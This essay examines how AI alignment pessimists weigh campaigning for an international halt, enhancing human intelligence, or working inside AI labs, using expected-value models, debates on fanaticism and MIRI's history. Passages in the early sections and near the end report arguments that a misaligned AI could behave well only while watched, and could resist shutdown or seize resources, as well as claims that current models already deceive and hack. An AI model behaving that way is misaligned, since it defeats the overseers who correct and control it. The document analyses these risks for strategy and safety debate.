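# Halting AI, enhancing human intelligence or working inside AI companies: how alignment pessimists choose between unlikely routes

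## The choice and the three routes

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers, or humanity as a whole, intend. Several companies say they want to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Alignment pessimists expect superintelligence to arrive before anyone has solved alignment, and they think the likely result is human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. They assign a low survival probability, which is the chance of avoiding both outcomes.

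They also tend to think that every known way of raising it will probably fail. They still have to choose, because people have limited time and funders have limited money. Some campaign for an international agreement to stop AI development, or at least slow it under supervision. Others want to produce smarter humans, who might solve a problem that today's researchers cannot. Still others take jobs at the companies that build AI and try to make the work less dangerous.

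### Why pessimists expect failure by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit, has argued the pessimistic case for about two decades. Its 2025 introductory essay, *The Problem*, starts from how companies make AI models. Engineers run an automatic training process that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the finished system is aiming at. Because training tests behaviour, a system with the intended goal can earn the same score as one that behaves well only while it is weak and under observation.

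An AI with the wrong goal could be dangerous without being hostile. MIRI compares superintelligence with the chess program Stockfish, which takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win. Gathering resources and stopping people from switching it off would similarly help a far more capable system achieve almost any long-term goal. Engineers usually get unfamiliar machines right by letting them fail and then fixing the faults, but if a machine can overpower its makers, they may not get the chance to fix it after the first serious failure. And if one company stops development out of caution, its competitors can continue.

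In that essay, MIRI's research leadership put the chance of extinction above 90%, assuming no aggressive response from governments. Few experts go that high, but considerable worry is common in the field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction once AI can outdo humans at every task.

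### What each route involves

A halt is an enforced international stop to work towards superintelligence until it can be done safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty for one. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so the limit is below what developers had already reached. Inspectors could enforce it because frontier training needs thousands of specialised, expensive chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also prohibit some research, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. People could keep using existing AI systems.

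A managed slowdown is an international deal that lets AI advance under agreed and verified limits instead of stopping it. The most detailed example is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a commentary by a writer who contributed to the scenario's text, reports the planners' estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies then keep training stronger models beneath a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, keep those systems confined, and put them to work on alignment.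 Superintelligence arrives in 2040, instead of in 2030 as it would have without the deal.

Plan A thus relies on stronger AI to do much of the alignment research, a step that supporters of a halt want to forbid. The disagreement is not always sharp. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also sketches a full shutdown, called Plan S, and in the online discussion one of its writers called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

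Human intelligence enhancement means raising human mental ability by biological or technical means, such as embryo selection or gene editing. A more radical form is whole-brain emulation, or uploading, which would copy a person's brain into software that could run faster than the original. MIRI's 2024 *Mission and Strategy Update* says that its two best-known figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of ability, but should first enhance people, for instance by uploading, and leave alignment to them. Soares also favored this route because he thought officials would find it hard to judge when AI research had become safe enough to resume, while it is easier to see whether an effort to emulate or enhance a human mind has worked.

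Inside-lab work means trying to reduce risk as an employee or close adviser of a company building frontier AI. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a Superalignment team in July 2023 and admitted in the announcement that its existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence. According to MIRI, OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later after a wave of resignations, and the team's leader, Jan Leike, said the company had badly under-resourced it. MIRI chose this case as a critic of the companies, and one team's fate cannot settle what insiders can do. The case does show that insiders depend on their employer, which controls the staff and the computers.

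### How MIRI came to the choice

MIRI's history includes most of these options, among them one that nobody in the pessimist camp now defends. Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. According to MIRI's 2024 update, the founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into the question, decided he had been completely wrong, and turned the institute towards alignment around 2003. For years afterwards, its leaders expected MIRI, or a group very like it, to build the first safe system.

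From about 2006 to 2012 MIRI mostly built communities of people interested in reasoning well and in risks to human survival. In 2013 it moved to Agent Foundations, a programme of mathematical research into how an idealised reasoning system would work, and in 2017 to projects that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this latest work had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for another plan.

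In 2023 MIRI turned to politics. It had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, but the public had turned out to be more receptive than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research and made an international halt its main objective, though it still thought success very unlikely. As a fallback, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development later if they decided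 to.

One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote to the 2024 update, arguing that research was MIRI's real strength. Over the following one to three years, she expected to achieve more by persuading decision makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus on the risks than by hoping for substantial regulation.

### Comparing long shots

MIRI did not need to believe that a halt was likely in order to prefer it. It needed to believe that its next year of work would do more good there than elsewhere. An everyday case makes the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose that a cat has gone missing and its owner has one free evening to look for it. (The figures are illustrative.)

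The expected value of a plan is the value of success multiplied by the chance of success. If the cat's return is worth £1,000 to the owner, a plan with a 20% chance of success has an expected value of £200. Suppose the neighbours have already covered the district with posters, which give that 20% chance. Another evening of putting up posters might raise it to 21%. Nobody has telephoned the animal shelters, and an evening of calls would have a 5% chance of finding the cat in one. The evening is better spent on calls, even though the posters are more likely to find the cat overall, because the calls have a larger marginal effect. The marginal effect is the change in the probability of a good outcome from one more unit of money or work.

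However, the calls add less than the full five points because posters and calls are substitutes, so if one brings the cat home, the other is no longer needed. If the two chances are independent, the calls help only in the 80% of cases where the posters fail, so they add four points, which is still more than one.

If the cat is too shy to catch by hand, a poster can bring in a sighting, but only a trap can catch the cat. Posters and the trap are then complements, because success in one makes the other more valuable and either alone is useless. With a 20% chance of a sighting and a trap that works half the time, the chance of recovery is 10%, and a perfect trap would double it. In general, if two independent efforts succeed with probabilities *p* and *q*, and either is enough, the overall chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and each extra point of *p* adds 1 − *q* points. If both are necessary,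 the chance is *pq*, and each extra point of *p* adds *q* points. A low *q* therefore makes work on *p* more valuable when either effort is enough, but nearly worthless when both are necessary.

Alignment pessimists all want roughly the same outcome, so they can mostly ignore how valuable it is and compare how much each route changes the probability of survival. A route can also lower that probability. A safety researcher may help a company to build stronger AI sooner, and a clumsy campaign may harden opposition to any treaty. Enhancement and a halt look like complements, because enhancement is slow and a halt would give it time, while a halt is more useful if somebody can use the extra years well. Inside-lab work and a halt are closer to substitutes, because an employee who solved alignment would remove most of the need to stop. But they can also be complements, since a managed slowdown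 would give companies longer to use what their safety researchers find. All this matters more for how a community divides its money and people among the routes than for any one member's career. Some philosophers doubt that expected value is the right guide at all when the chances are very small.

### The pace of AI in late 2026

Every route is a race against AI progress, which sped up during 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes on half its attempts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the longest horizon on METR's software tasks at about five hours in January 2026. A model released two and a half months after the one with that horizon reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling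 every four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially in the November update, which added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), part of that update, adds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. AI also does a growing share of the research behind the next generation of models. The central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's own contribution.

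### Where the camps part

Forecasters disagree about how much time these figures leave. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast by members of the AI Futures Project, cites METR's estimate as the biggest single reason to expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence behind the change because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

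Naam (2026) reads the record differently in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's benchmark overstate the tasks that AI can handle in real work by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. A gap of that size is not very reassuring in itself, because it amounts to a little over five doublings, or 20 to 21 months if horizons double every four months. Naam's stronger point is that the gap has been widening. METR's own tests of judgment give him some support. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. If the 2027 forecast is right, a child born through embryo selection today will still be a toddler when the decisive systems arrive, so enhancement by that method can help only if a halt or a long slowdown comes first.

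The likelihood of a halt is harder to estimate because there is no trend to extend. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Kokotajlo, whose Plan A is less demanding, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that it is still good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". This may seem unrealistic to people who expect opinion to move gradually, but those who think a serious but survivable AI accident could change it within weeks have good reason to draft a treaty and build an off switch beforehand, even if a halt is unlikely.

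Short timelines make working inside AI companies look more valuable, since the people already at a few companies may be the only ones close enough to influence what happens. But a short timeline usually also means a fierce race, in which a company has the least room to act on their advice. MIRI regards the industry's alignment work as minimal and often as cover to ward off regulation. Pessimists who join the companies anyway are betting that some decisions there are still open and that it matters who takes part in them.

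## Rules for choosing when every route will probably fail

The missing-cat calculation also applies to campaigners and safety researchers, provided it includes an enforced halt, the one event that would change everyone's prospects.

### A model of survival

Let *p* be the probability of a halt, *h* the survival probability with a halt, and *n* the survival probability without one. The overall survival probability *S* is then

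*S* = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *n*

Campaigning for a halt aims to raise *p*, the probability of a halt. If *h* and *n* are the chances of survival with and without a halt, raising *p* by Δ*p* adds Δ*p* × (*h* − *n*) to the overall chance of survival. Work inside AI companies mostly raises *n*, which matters only if there is no halt, so raising *n* by Δ*n* adds (1 − *p*) × Δ*n*.

Suppose two people both put the chance of a halt at 5% and think a year of campaigning by a certain team would raise it to 6%. One is a pessimist about alignment, while the other is an optimist who expects the team would achieve twice as much by working in an AI company instead. These figures are illustrative.

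| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a halt (*p*) | 5% | 5% |
| Survival with a halt (*h*) | 60% | 85% |
| Survival without a halt (*n*) | 5% | 70% |
| Overall survival (*S*) | 7.75% | 70.75% |
| What lab work adds to *n* | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| **Gain in *S* from campaigning** | **0.55 points** | **0.15 points** |
| **Gain in *S* from lab work** | **0.475 points** | **0.95 points** |

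The pessimist should send the team to campaign and the optimist should send it to a company, even though they agree on how unlikely a halt is and how much the campaign would change its probability. They disagree about what lab work can achieve and about the gap *h* − *n*, which is 55 points for the pessimist and 15 for the optimist.

The value of campaigning does not depend directly on *p*. To the pessimist, a move from 5% to 6% is worth as much as a move from 40% to 41%. "It will never happen" is therefore a good objection to advocacy only if a low *p* is a sign that *p* is hard to move, which it often is. Going from 5% to 6% multiplies the odds of a halt (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) by about 1.21. If the same campaign multiplied the odds by that factor starting from 0.5%, it would add only 0.11 points to *p* and 0.06 points to the pessimist's survival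 probability, and lab work would be far better.

The pessimist's choice is close even when *n*, the chance of survival without a halt, is 5%. Lab work is the better choice if the campaign adds less than 0.86 points to *p*, if the team could add 0.6 points to *n* instead of 0.5, or if *n* is above 12.5%. The optimist's choice is much more secure. When *n* is already 70%, a halt can raise the chance of survival by at most 30 points, so a one-point rise in *p* adds at most 0.3 points.

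Most real work affects more than one of the three quantities. For small changes,

Δ*S* ≈ Δ*p* × (*h* − *n*) + *p* × Δ*h* + (1 − *p*) × Δ*n*

A campaign that fails to win a halt may still win a safety law, which raises *n*. Alignment research done in a company may also be useful during a halt, which raises *h*. But a respected researcher who joins a company may make the company's work look safer than it is. If that lowered *p* by 0.2 points, it would lower the chance of survival by 0.11 points and reduce the net benefit of the lab work from 0.475 points to 0.365. Human intelligence enhancement mostly raises *h*, and at a *p* of 5% it would have to raise *h* by 11 points to help as much as a one-point rise in *p*.

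The gap is also easy to misjudge. Governments would be most likely to agree to a halt after a bad accident, when the companies would probably be more careful even without a treaty. Suppose the chance of survival without a halt would then be 25%, rather than the 5% the pessimist expects on average. The treaty would add 35 points instead of 55, the campaign would be worth 0.35, and lab work would be worth more. Some critics think the gap could even be negative, for instance if a halt drove development into secret military projects, in which case a successful campaign would do harm.

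### Counting survival in bits

In April 2022, Yudkowsky proposed a different way to measure progress, which he called death with dignity. He thought by then that humanity would almost certainly fail, and he was partly worried about morale. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, quotes his complaint that "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". Yudkowsky suggested that people aim for humanity to die with slightly more dignity than it otherwise would, and defined dignity as the log-odds of survival. He published this on April Fools' Day, but Ladish had heard him say nearly all of it on other days and took most of it to be serious.

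The log-odds of survival are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of failure. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% moves the odds from 1:99 to 2:98, a gain of about 1.01 bits, while raising it from 50% to 51% gains about 0.06 bits. Both steps have the same expected value, though, because each adds one percentage point, or about 80 million lives on average in a world of eight billion people.

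A person with one set of estimates will make the same decision on either scale, because log-odds rise whenever probability rises. The pessimist in the table gains 0.108 bits from campaigning and 0.093 from lab work, so campaigning still ranks above lab work.

Averaging bits across different pictures of the world can favor the worse project. Imagine a funder who thinks it equally likely that alignment is very hard, with survival at 1%, and that it is fairly easy, with survival at 50%. One project would add one percentage point to survival, but only in the hard world. Another would add five points, but only in the easy world. The first project gains 0.51 bits on average and the second only 0.14, so a funder who went by average bits would choose the first. Yet the first adds only 0.5 points to the overall probability of survival, while the second adds 2.5. The funder can avoid this error by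 combining the two pictures into a single probability before taking any logarithm.

Log-odds are more useful for describing how hard progress is than for choosing where to work. If a given amount of good work tends to add about one bit, it raises a survival probability of 1% by one percentage point and a probability of 50% by nearly 17 points. Yudkowsky seems to have adjusted his effort accordingly. He wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance was around 50%, and that he now allowed himself to try a little less. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower can use bits to see that their work still achieves something, but they will choose better between routes by comparing how much each changes the probability itself.

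### Outs and convenient assumptions

Ladish, who works on AI safety, accepted Yudkowsky's goal but disliked the phrase "dying with dignity", which suggests to most people a patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind and would lose by playing safely looks for an "out", a card that could still win the game, and plays as though it might come up. Ladish thought that his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and that only the mindset differed. Which mindset keeps people working longer probably varies from person to person. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, later questioned their shared premise that failure is likely in his essay *Success without dignity*.

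Playing to outs resembles another common rule, that people should plan only for the worlds in which their work could matter. A sound argument for this rule is that worlds in which a project has no effect add nothing to its expected value. A biologist who thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence is more than twenty years away may reasonably work on something that would help only in that case.

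The biologist must still multiply the project's benefit in the slow world by the 20% chance that progress is slow. Suppose, again for illustration, that the biology project would add five percentage points to the chance of survival in the slow world, and that another project would add 1.5 points in every world. The biology project is then worth one point overall, which is less than the other project. If the biologist assumes that progress will be slow, the biology project seems to be worth five points and wrongly looks like the better choice. That assumption also leads the biologist to overlook any harm the project does in the other 80% of cases.

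Yudkowsky warned about people who repeatedly make convenient assumptions. Someone learns of a problem that would make their plan hopeless, reasons that everyone is doomed if the problem is real, and proceeds as if it weren't. Then they do the same with the next problem. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being right and they are independent, a plan that needs one of them has at most a 20% chance of working, a plan that needs three has at most 0.8%, and a plan that needs five has at most about 0.03%. Yudkowsky thought that if such an argument were ever valid, a person could use it only once, and that people who use it usually don't count how many times they have done so.

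He added that plans in an untested field nearly always turn out to be harder than they look, so a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working has in practice none. This is a rule of thumb, and he offered no data for it. If the rule is right, every route here, including treaties, is less likely to work than it seems, especially plans with the most untried parts. He advised getting into a position to benefit from a lucky surprise without betting on any particular one. The "off switch" that MIRI wants governments to build fits this advice, because it would be useful after many kinds of accident or change of mind.

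Ladish saw the danger and distinguished unlikely things that are comfortable to believe from things that have to work if humanity is to survive. He argued that any successful plan probably needs several things to go right, so it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail. A treaty campaigner can therefore leave the verification technology to somebody else.

A step can be necessary and still be a poor choice to work on if the other steps will probably fail. If survival needs five independent steps and each has a 50% chance, the plan has a 3.1% chance, and raising one step to 60% adds about 0.6 percentage points. If the other four steps have a 10% chance each, the same improvement adds 0.001 points. A campaigner who leaves verification to others should therefore have some idea of how likely those others are to succeed.

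### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a simpler rule, maxipok, which says that people who want to do impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* explains that such a catastrophe includes extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. If an OK outcome means survival in the model, maxipok amounts to maximising *S* and gives the same answers as the table. A step from 1% to 2% then counts the same as a step from 50% to 51%.

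The rule ignores differences among futures in which humanity survives. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that it depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy, that nearly all possible futures are either close to the best or close to worthless. They doubt this because groups may divide the future's resources in any proportion, and some will use their share much better than others. They also think it reasonably likely that some values or institutions will become permanent in the coming century, so choices unrelated to extinction could have lasting effects.

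Their example is a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but also lock in authoritarian rule and make every later century 5% less valuable. Under maxipok, everyone should support it. But a 99% chance of a future worth 100 is better than a certain future worth 95.

MacAskill and Assadi are right about that case, but their objection has less force for someone who starts from a low survival probability. The pessimist in the table has an *S* of 7.75%. Raising it by one percentage point, to 8.75%, would justify losing up to 11% of the value of every surviving future. For the optimist, who starts at 70.75%, the same one-point gain would justify losing only up to 1.4%. Pessimists can therefore use maxipok as a fair approximation, but optimists need to examine closely how a treaty would affect political freedom. Even a pessimist should check which outcomes count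 as acceptable. The model counts a permanent human dictatorship as survival, because people have neither died out nor lost control to AI, but a bad enough one would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

All these rules resemble an argument that most people find absurd, which is that if the future is valuable enough, almost any chance of saving it seems to justify almost any sacrifice.

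*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the worry as a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money. Pascal sensibly refuses, because the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to pay. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. The expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. If he made a mistake, it was perhaps to commit to a probability before the mugger named the prize.

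*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) moves the scene to a pub, where a stranger wants a free pint. He argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny but real chance that an everyday action will affect it, without claiming any magical powers.

Some philosophers think Pascal was right to pay the mugger. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2022) argues that for any modest good and any probability above zero, however small, a gamble with that probability of winning is better than having the modest good for certain if the prize is large enough. He admits this is counterintuitive but points out that people are bad at judging small risks. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

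One of Wilkinson's arguments proceeds in small steps. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Saving vastly more lives with a very slightly lower probability seems better again. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of success is below one in a million, and if each gamble is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say that at some point no increase in the number of lives saved can make up for a tiny drop in probability. Wilkinson concedes that many people would accept this.

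Another argument in the same paper is harder to escape. Suppose someone turns down a long shot because its probability of success is too small. They are also unsure how much good the world contains overall, partly because nobody knows exactly how happy people were in ancient Egypt. No present choice can affect that happiness, but it counts towards the total. Wilkinson shows that if this uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, adding it to both options gives the long shot at least as good a chance as the safe option of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. An option with that property is surely better, so the person must take the gamble they refused. Yet they also know that if they learned how happy the ancient Egyptians were, they would refuse it again, whatever the answer.

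Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, drew the opposite lesson from the mugging. Monton argues that people who always maximize expected utility will, in some situations, very probably end up destitute for no good reason, so they should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay, traces this idea to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. Monton also argues, as Wilkinson reports, that a person lives only once and has no long run in which rare successes could make up for failures. This is a good reason for caution with one's own life and savings, but a weaker one in ethics, where a great many people make separate choices and some of the long shots will succeed.

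Monton's rule needs a principled way to decide what counts as a single possibility, because any likely event is a collection of unlikely ones. But fanaticism is hardly better. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* observes that nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is out of reach, and that under fanaticism any chance of it is better than any finite good. A consistent fanatic would therefore have to drop AI safety and pursue infinite value. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) takes a middle position, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and excludes only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and of its opposite.

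### One person's share of the odds

Alignment pessimists don't need to resolve most of this dispute, because a 5% chance is not tiny in the relevant sense. People buy insurance and have operations because of smaller risks. The pessimist in the table also doesn't rely on astronomical numbers of future people, since the eight billion people alive today are enough to make a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival extremely valuable.

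The probabilities become tiny only when a movement's effort is divided among its members. Suppose that 10,000 people, a number chosen for illustration, could raise *p* from 5% to 6% by working for a year. If they contribute equally, each adds one chance in a million. With the pessimist's gap of 55 points, each person's work raises the chance of survival by 0.55 in a million, which saves about 4,400 of the people now alive on average, although almost certainly no single member will make the difference.

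The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* compares work on causes where each person has little chance of making a difference to voting in an election, which few people would call a mugging. If 10,000 campaigners each added one in a million to the chance of success, but rounded that down to zero, they would all stay at home and a full percentage point of that chance would be lost. A rule for ignoring small probabilities makes more sense when people apply it to the group's combined effort. The mugger's victim belongs to no group whose combined effort has a reasonable chance of success.

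Campaigners also differ from the mugger in that they try to shift the balance between existing chances of survival and doom, while the mugger offers a tiny chance of a good outcome that would otherwise be impossible. An online *Summary* of Tarsney's earlier paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism* makes this point and sets out what it would take to ignore even such shifts. One would have to hold that some definite improvement to the world is better than a small enough shift of probability from any outcome to any other, however bad the first and however good the second. Tarsney argues that a person who follows this principle can make a long series of choices, each apparently an improvement on the last, and end up where they started.

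None of this obliges anyone to give up everything for a one-in-a-million chance. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* grants that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical, even though it rarely matters on any one trip. But the essay denies that this makes it intuitively justified to make arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge payoff. The size of the sacrifice surely matters too, since wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort and a career takes years of work.

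Monton's rule does count against the most extreme pessimists. Someone who puts survival at one in a billion, and thinks the whole movement could at best double it, is offering a tiny probability of an enormous prize. MIRI's leaders, however, have put extinction above 90%, which is compatible with a survival probability of several percent. Donors would do well to ask campaigners which of these positions they hold and how much they expect the work to change the odds, since a campaigner who cites only the size of the stakes is making the same argument as the mugger.

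### What long odds cannot justify

Yudkowsky and Ladish both reject lying, stealing and violence, even when survival is at stake and ordinary methods will probably fail. Their reasons are partly practical. Ladish says that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work. Yudkowsky thought such plans were usually harmful, because the people who invent them also dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed anyway.

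The model can represent such harm. An attack on a data centre might have a 10% chance of raising *p* by one point by causing alarm, and a 50% chance of lowering *p* by one point by discrediting everyone who wants a halt. On these illustrative figures, the attack lowers *p* by 0.4 points on average and the pessimist's survival probability by 0.22 points, before counting anyone hurt. The attacker, who is desperate and has probably consulted nobody, is also badly placed to estimate the two chances.

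Lies do damage more slowly. A campaign could exaggerate the chance of a halt to raise money, or a company's safety team could hide its doubts to keep the staff calm. Yudkowsky replied that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. He expected any real chance of survival to come without warning and require people to act together quickly, and people who have been deceived for years have little reason to join in. A treaty between rival powers would need the same kind of trust.

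Yudkowsky also argued that expecting failure gives a person less reason to break ethical rules, contrary to the usual fear about pessimists. Many people hold that it is wrong to lie or to harm someone even for a good end, but make an exception if doing so would prevent a catastrophe. That exception requires the act to prevent the catastrophe, or at least have a good chance of doing so, and a person who expects every plan to fail cannot meet that condition. Yudkowsky therefore thought himself relatively safe to be around, since he saw no point in abandoning his ethics for a scheme that would not save the world.

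The argument that "it will fail anyway" works well for someone who thinks nothing will help. It doesn't answer someone who puts survival near 50% and is convinced that one well-placed lie would add ten percentage points. Two objections to the lie remain. People who feel certain of such things are usually mistaken, and the victims have rights that a stranger's calculation doesn't remove. Most people would say the second objection is enough on its own. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, has to rely on the first, and so has to be honest about how often confident schemers have been wrong.

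Force used by governments under a treaty differs from private violence because a treaty can state in advance what it forbids, give the offender a warning and a chance to comply, and leave the decision to people who are accountable for it. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and critics accused him of encouraging violence. Enforcement under a treaty still has to pass the same test as every other option here. If a strike carried a serious risk of nuclear war, that risk would lower *h*, and so reduce the value of the halt the strike was meant to protect.

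## The case for seeking a full halt at long odds

Most people who campaign for a full halt do not expect to get one. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba (2024), MIRI's communications manager, wrote that the institute's objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. When a reader asked in the comments what she hoped the policy would achieve, she replied that MIRI's proposals were "an incredible longshot", and later that "we mostly just expect to die". She was not speaking for Yudkowsky or Soares. She said Yudkowsky was more hopeful about politics than he had been a few years earlier, but still did not expect it to work.

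The case for seeking a full halt despite the long odds rests on four claims: survival without a halt is close to impossible, no technical programme has better prospects, governments can change their minds quickly, and they will do so only if somebody tells them plainly how bad the situation is.

### Survival without a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares put the first claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Scher and colleagues quote it, the claim is limited to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's level of understanding. MIRI does not want a permanent ban, and says in a footnote to its strategy that it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter machines.

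If *n*, the probability of survival without a halt, is near zero, then almost all of humanity's chance of survival comes from a halt, however unlikely one is. For illustration, if the chance of a halt is 5%, and the chance of survival is 50% with a halt and 1% without, overall survival is 3.45%, and 2.5 of those points come from the halt. Raising the chance of a halt by one point adds 0.49 points to overall survival. To match that, safety researchers in the companies would have to raise *n* from 1% to about 1.5%, a relative increase of about half. The argument depends on survival being very unlikely without a halt, and it weakens as *n* rises.

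Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has argued with MIRI about strategy since 2011, thinks the institute is probably too confident about how hard alignment is. In 2011 he wanted humanity to enhance people before attempting alignment, and he thought MIRI was overconfident in believing it could quickly build safe AI itself. Responding to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, he wrote that it was probably overconfident again, because nobody can know so far in advance how difficult alignment will be. He put the chance of doom through alignment failure at about 50%, and the chance of doom even if alignment succeeds at about 50% too. He counted both extinction and the loss of most of the future's value as doom.

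Dai's figures imply a 25% chance of a good outcome. A halt that solved alignment for certain and did nothing else would raise that to 50%, a gain of 25 points, less than half the gap for the pessimist in the earlier table. A campaign for a halt is still worth something on these numbers, and Dai thought they more than justified something like a pause. But he would need less persuading than Yudkowsky to work on something else.

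The AI researcher Matthew Barnett went further in the discussion under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. He understood MIRI to put the chance of doom this century above 80% without a global pause; his own estimate was below 20%. He complained that MIRI argues by analogy and makes no novel predictions that anyone could check before the disaster it expects. Another critic said that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving program, had played down computing power, and had mocked the neural-network approach that eventually worked.

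Yudkowsky answers the complaint about predictions by arguing that an endpoint can be easier to foresee than the path to it. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human, even without being able to predict its moves. That is true, but people know Stockfish will win because they have watched it play, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. Duncan Sabien, who defends the book, says that MIRI's old warnings about deception, hacking and brittle goals are coming true in current models. This is fair evidence that training does not reliably produce the goals developers want. It is weaker evidence that the chance of survival is near zero, since developers have been finding these faults in systems still too weak to do irreparable harm.

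A more useful defence came from a commenter who reported that Soares's case for doom above 80% rests on several separate routes to disaster rather than a single chain of events. If disaster requires four events that each have a 90% chance, its probability is only 66%, whereas three independent routes with a 50% chance each make it 87.5% likely. However, the commenter did not know what Soares's routes were, and without a list nobody can judge whether they are independent.

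Not all of MIRI's staff hold the near-zero view. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said that on some days he would put the chance of a very bad outcome at 75% or more, and on others at 25%. Suppose the chance of survival with a halt is 85%, the figure assigned to the optimist in the earlier table. A halt would then raise the chance of survival by 60 points if the risk without one is 75%, but by only 10 points if it is 25%, so a year of campaigning is worth six times as much in the first case.

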